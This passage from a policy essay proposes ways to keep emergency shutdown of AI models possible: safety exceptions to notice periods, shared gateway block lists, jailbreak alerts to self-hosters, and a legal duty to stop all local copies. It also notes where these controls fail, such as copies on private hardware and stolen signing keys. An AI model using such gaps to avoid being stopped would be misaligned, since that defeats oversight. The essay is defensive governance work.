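How customers react may also depend on how a government uses its power. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not published the order. Without seeing it, customers could not judge whether the danger was real or whether their next model might be at risk. If a government explained a withdrawal publicly and offered a clear way to appeal, customers would have less reason to leave, though anyone who can't tolerate an interruption would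 still need a hedge.

### Hedges that keep a stop possible

Customers can protect themselves without making every withdrawal harder. Four designs would help, and the exception to notice periods is already common.

OpenAI, Google Cloud and Anthropic already reserve the right to shorten or skip their notice periods for some safety or security reasons. A customer that negotiates six months' notice should accept a similar exception.

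A provider could abuse the exception by describing an ordinary retirement as a safety measure, perhaps to free expensive hardware. To discourage this, the contract could stop the customer's fees from the first day and require the provider to give a written reason within 24 hours. If publishing the reason would help attackers, the provider could give it to an independent evaluator instead. If the evaluator found no serious safety concern, the ordinary notice terms would apply again. The penalty for an honest mistake should stay small, or the provider will wait too long to act.

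**Shared block lists in routing layers.** An incident organization could publish a list of models that gateways should stop using. Each entry would name the affected models and versions, give a reason and state when the block expires. Gateways would check the list every few minutes and remove those models from every alias. One entry could cover several models with the same flaw, so gateways would not fail over from one dangerous model to another. An entry could also cover the same open weights at all 11 hosts.

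It isn't clear whether any gateway company has adopted a shared list of this kind. Much of the technology exists, since gateways can already exclude a model. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use and found that 15 already had a technical basis in commercial products, but that this readiness depends on the cooperation of the organization running the model. A company that operates its own gateway could ignore the list.

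A block list could also be misused. A competitor might try to get a rival's model listed, a government might use it to avoid issuing a formal order, and an attacker who stole the signing key could cause a large outage. LiteLLM's unrevoked master key shows how easily that could happen. Requiring two independent organizations to sign each entry would reduce these risks, and so would making entries expire after 72 hours unless both organizations renewed them. Hospitals and emergency services might need permission to override a block for a named task, with a record of who did so.

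**Incident alerts to self-hosters.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the developer of an open-weight model can't be sure users will install a fix. The developer often doesn't know who the users are, either. Organizations that run capable models could register a contact address to receive alerts about new jailbreaks or dangerous behavior. Each alert would include a filter to install and instructions for stopping the model if the filter fails.

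The software industry has a similar practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which affected companies learn about a flaw before the public does. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using it among AI developers. Extending it to self-hosters seems a natural next step, though it is unclear whether any developer of open-weight models runs such a service.

Attackers would try to get the alerts too. GLM-5.3 has already turned fixes for Firefox into working attacks, and a detailed description of a jailbreak would be even easier to use. The first alert should therefore contain the filter but not the full method. Criminals might also send false alerts to make companies shut down working systems or install malicious software, so recipients should check the sender's digital signature before acting on an alert.

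**A local shutdown duty.** A law could require organizations that run highly capable models to keep a list of every copy, be able to stop all copies within a set time, and stop them when a competent authority orders it. In the 100-workload example, officials could then order the last 15 workloads stopped. The insurer already needs much the same list and procedure for its own emergencies.

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act leaves out models that organizations run only for themselves, but the EU's AI Act contains a narrower version of this duty. Article 26 requires organizations that use an AI system the law classes as high-risk to suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Whether the duty applies depends on how they use the system, so it doesn't cover every copy of a capable model.

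The duty would work best with businesses that want to obey the law. Cloud companies could help enforce it on rented servers, but officials might never find a copy on private hardware. Ansari rates none of the 20 controls as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

A government could also use the duty to silence a newspaper or cripple a political opponent's campaign. The law should limit orders to defined emergencies, apply only to models above a certain level of capability, and let a court review each order within days. It should also leave the switch with the organization that runs the model. A remote switch would give attackers a way to shut down many organizations' models at once, and it would bring back the risk that led those organizations to host their own models, which is that an outsider could cut off their access.

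For the same reason, the order would have to come from the government of the country where the copy runs. A French ministry might accept a duty to obey French authorities, but it probably wouldn't buy its own servers and then let the US government shut them down. Stopping the same model in both countries would still require orders from both governments.
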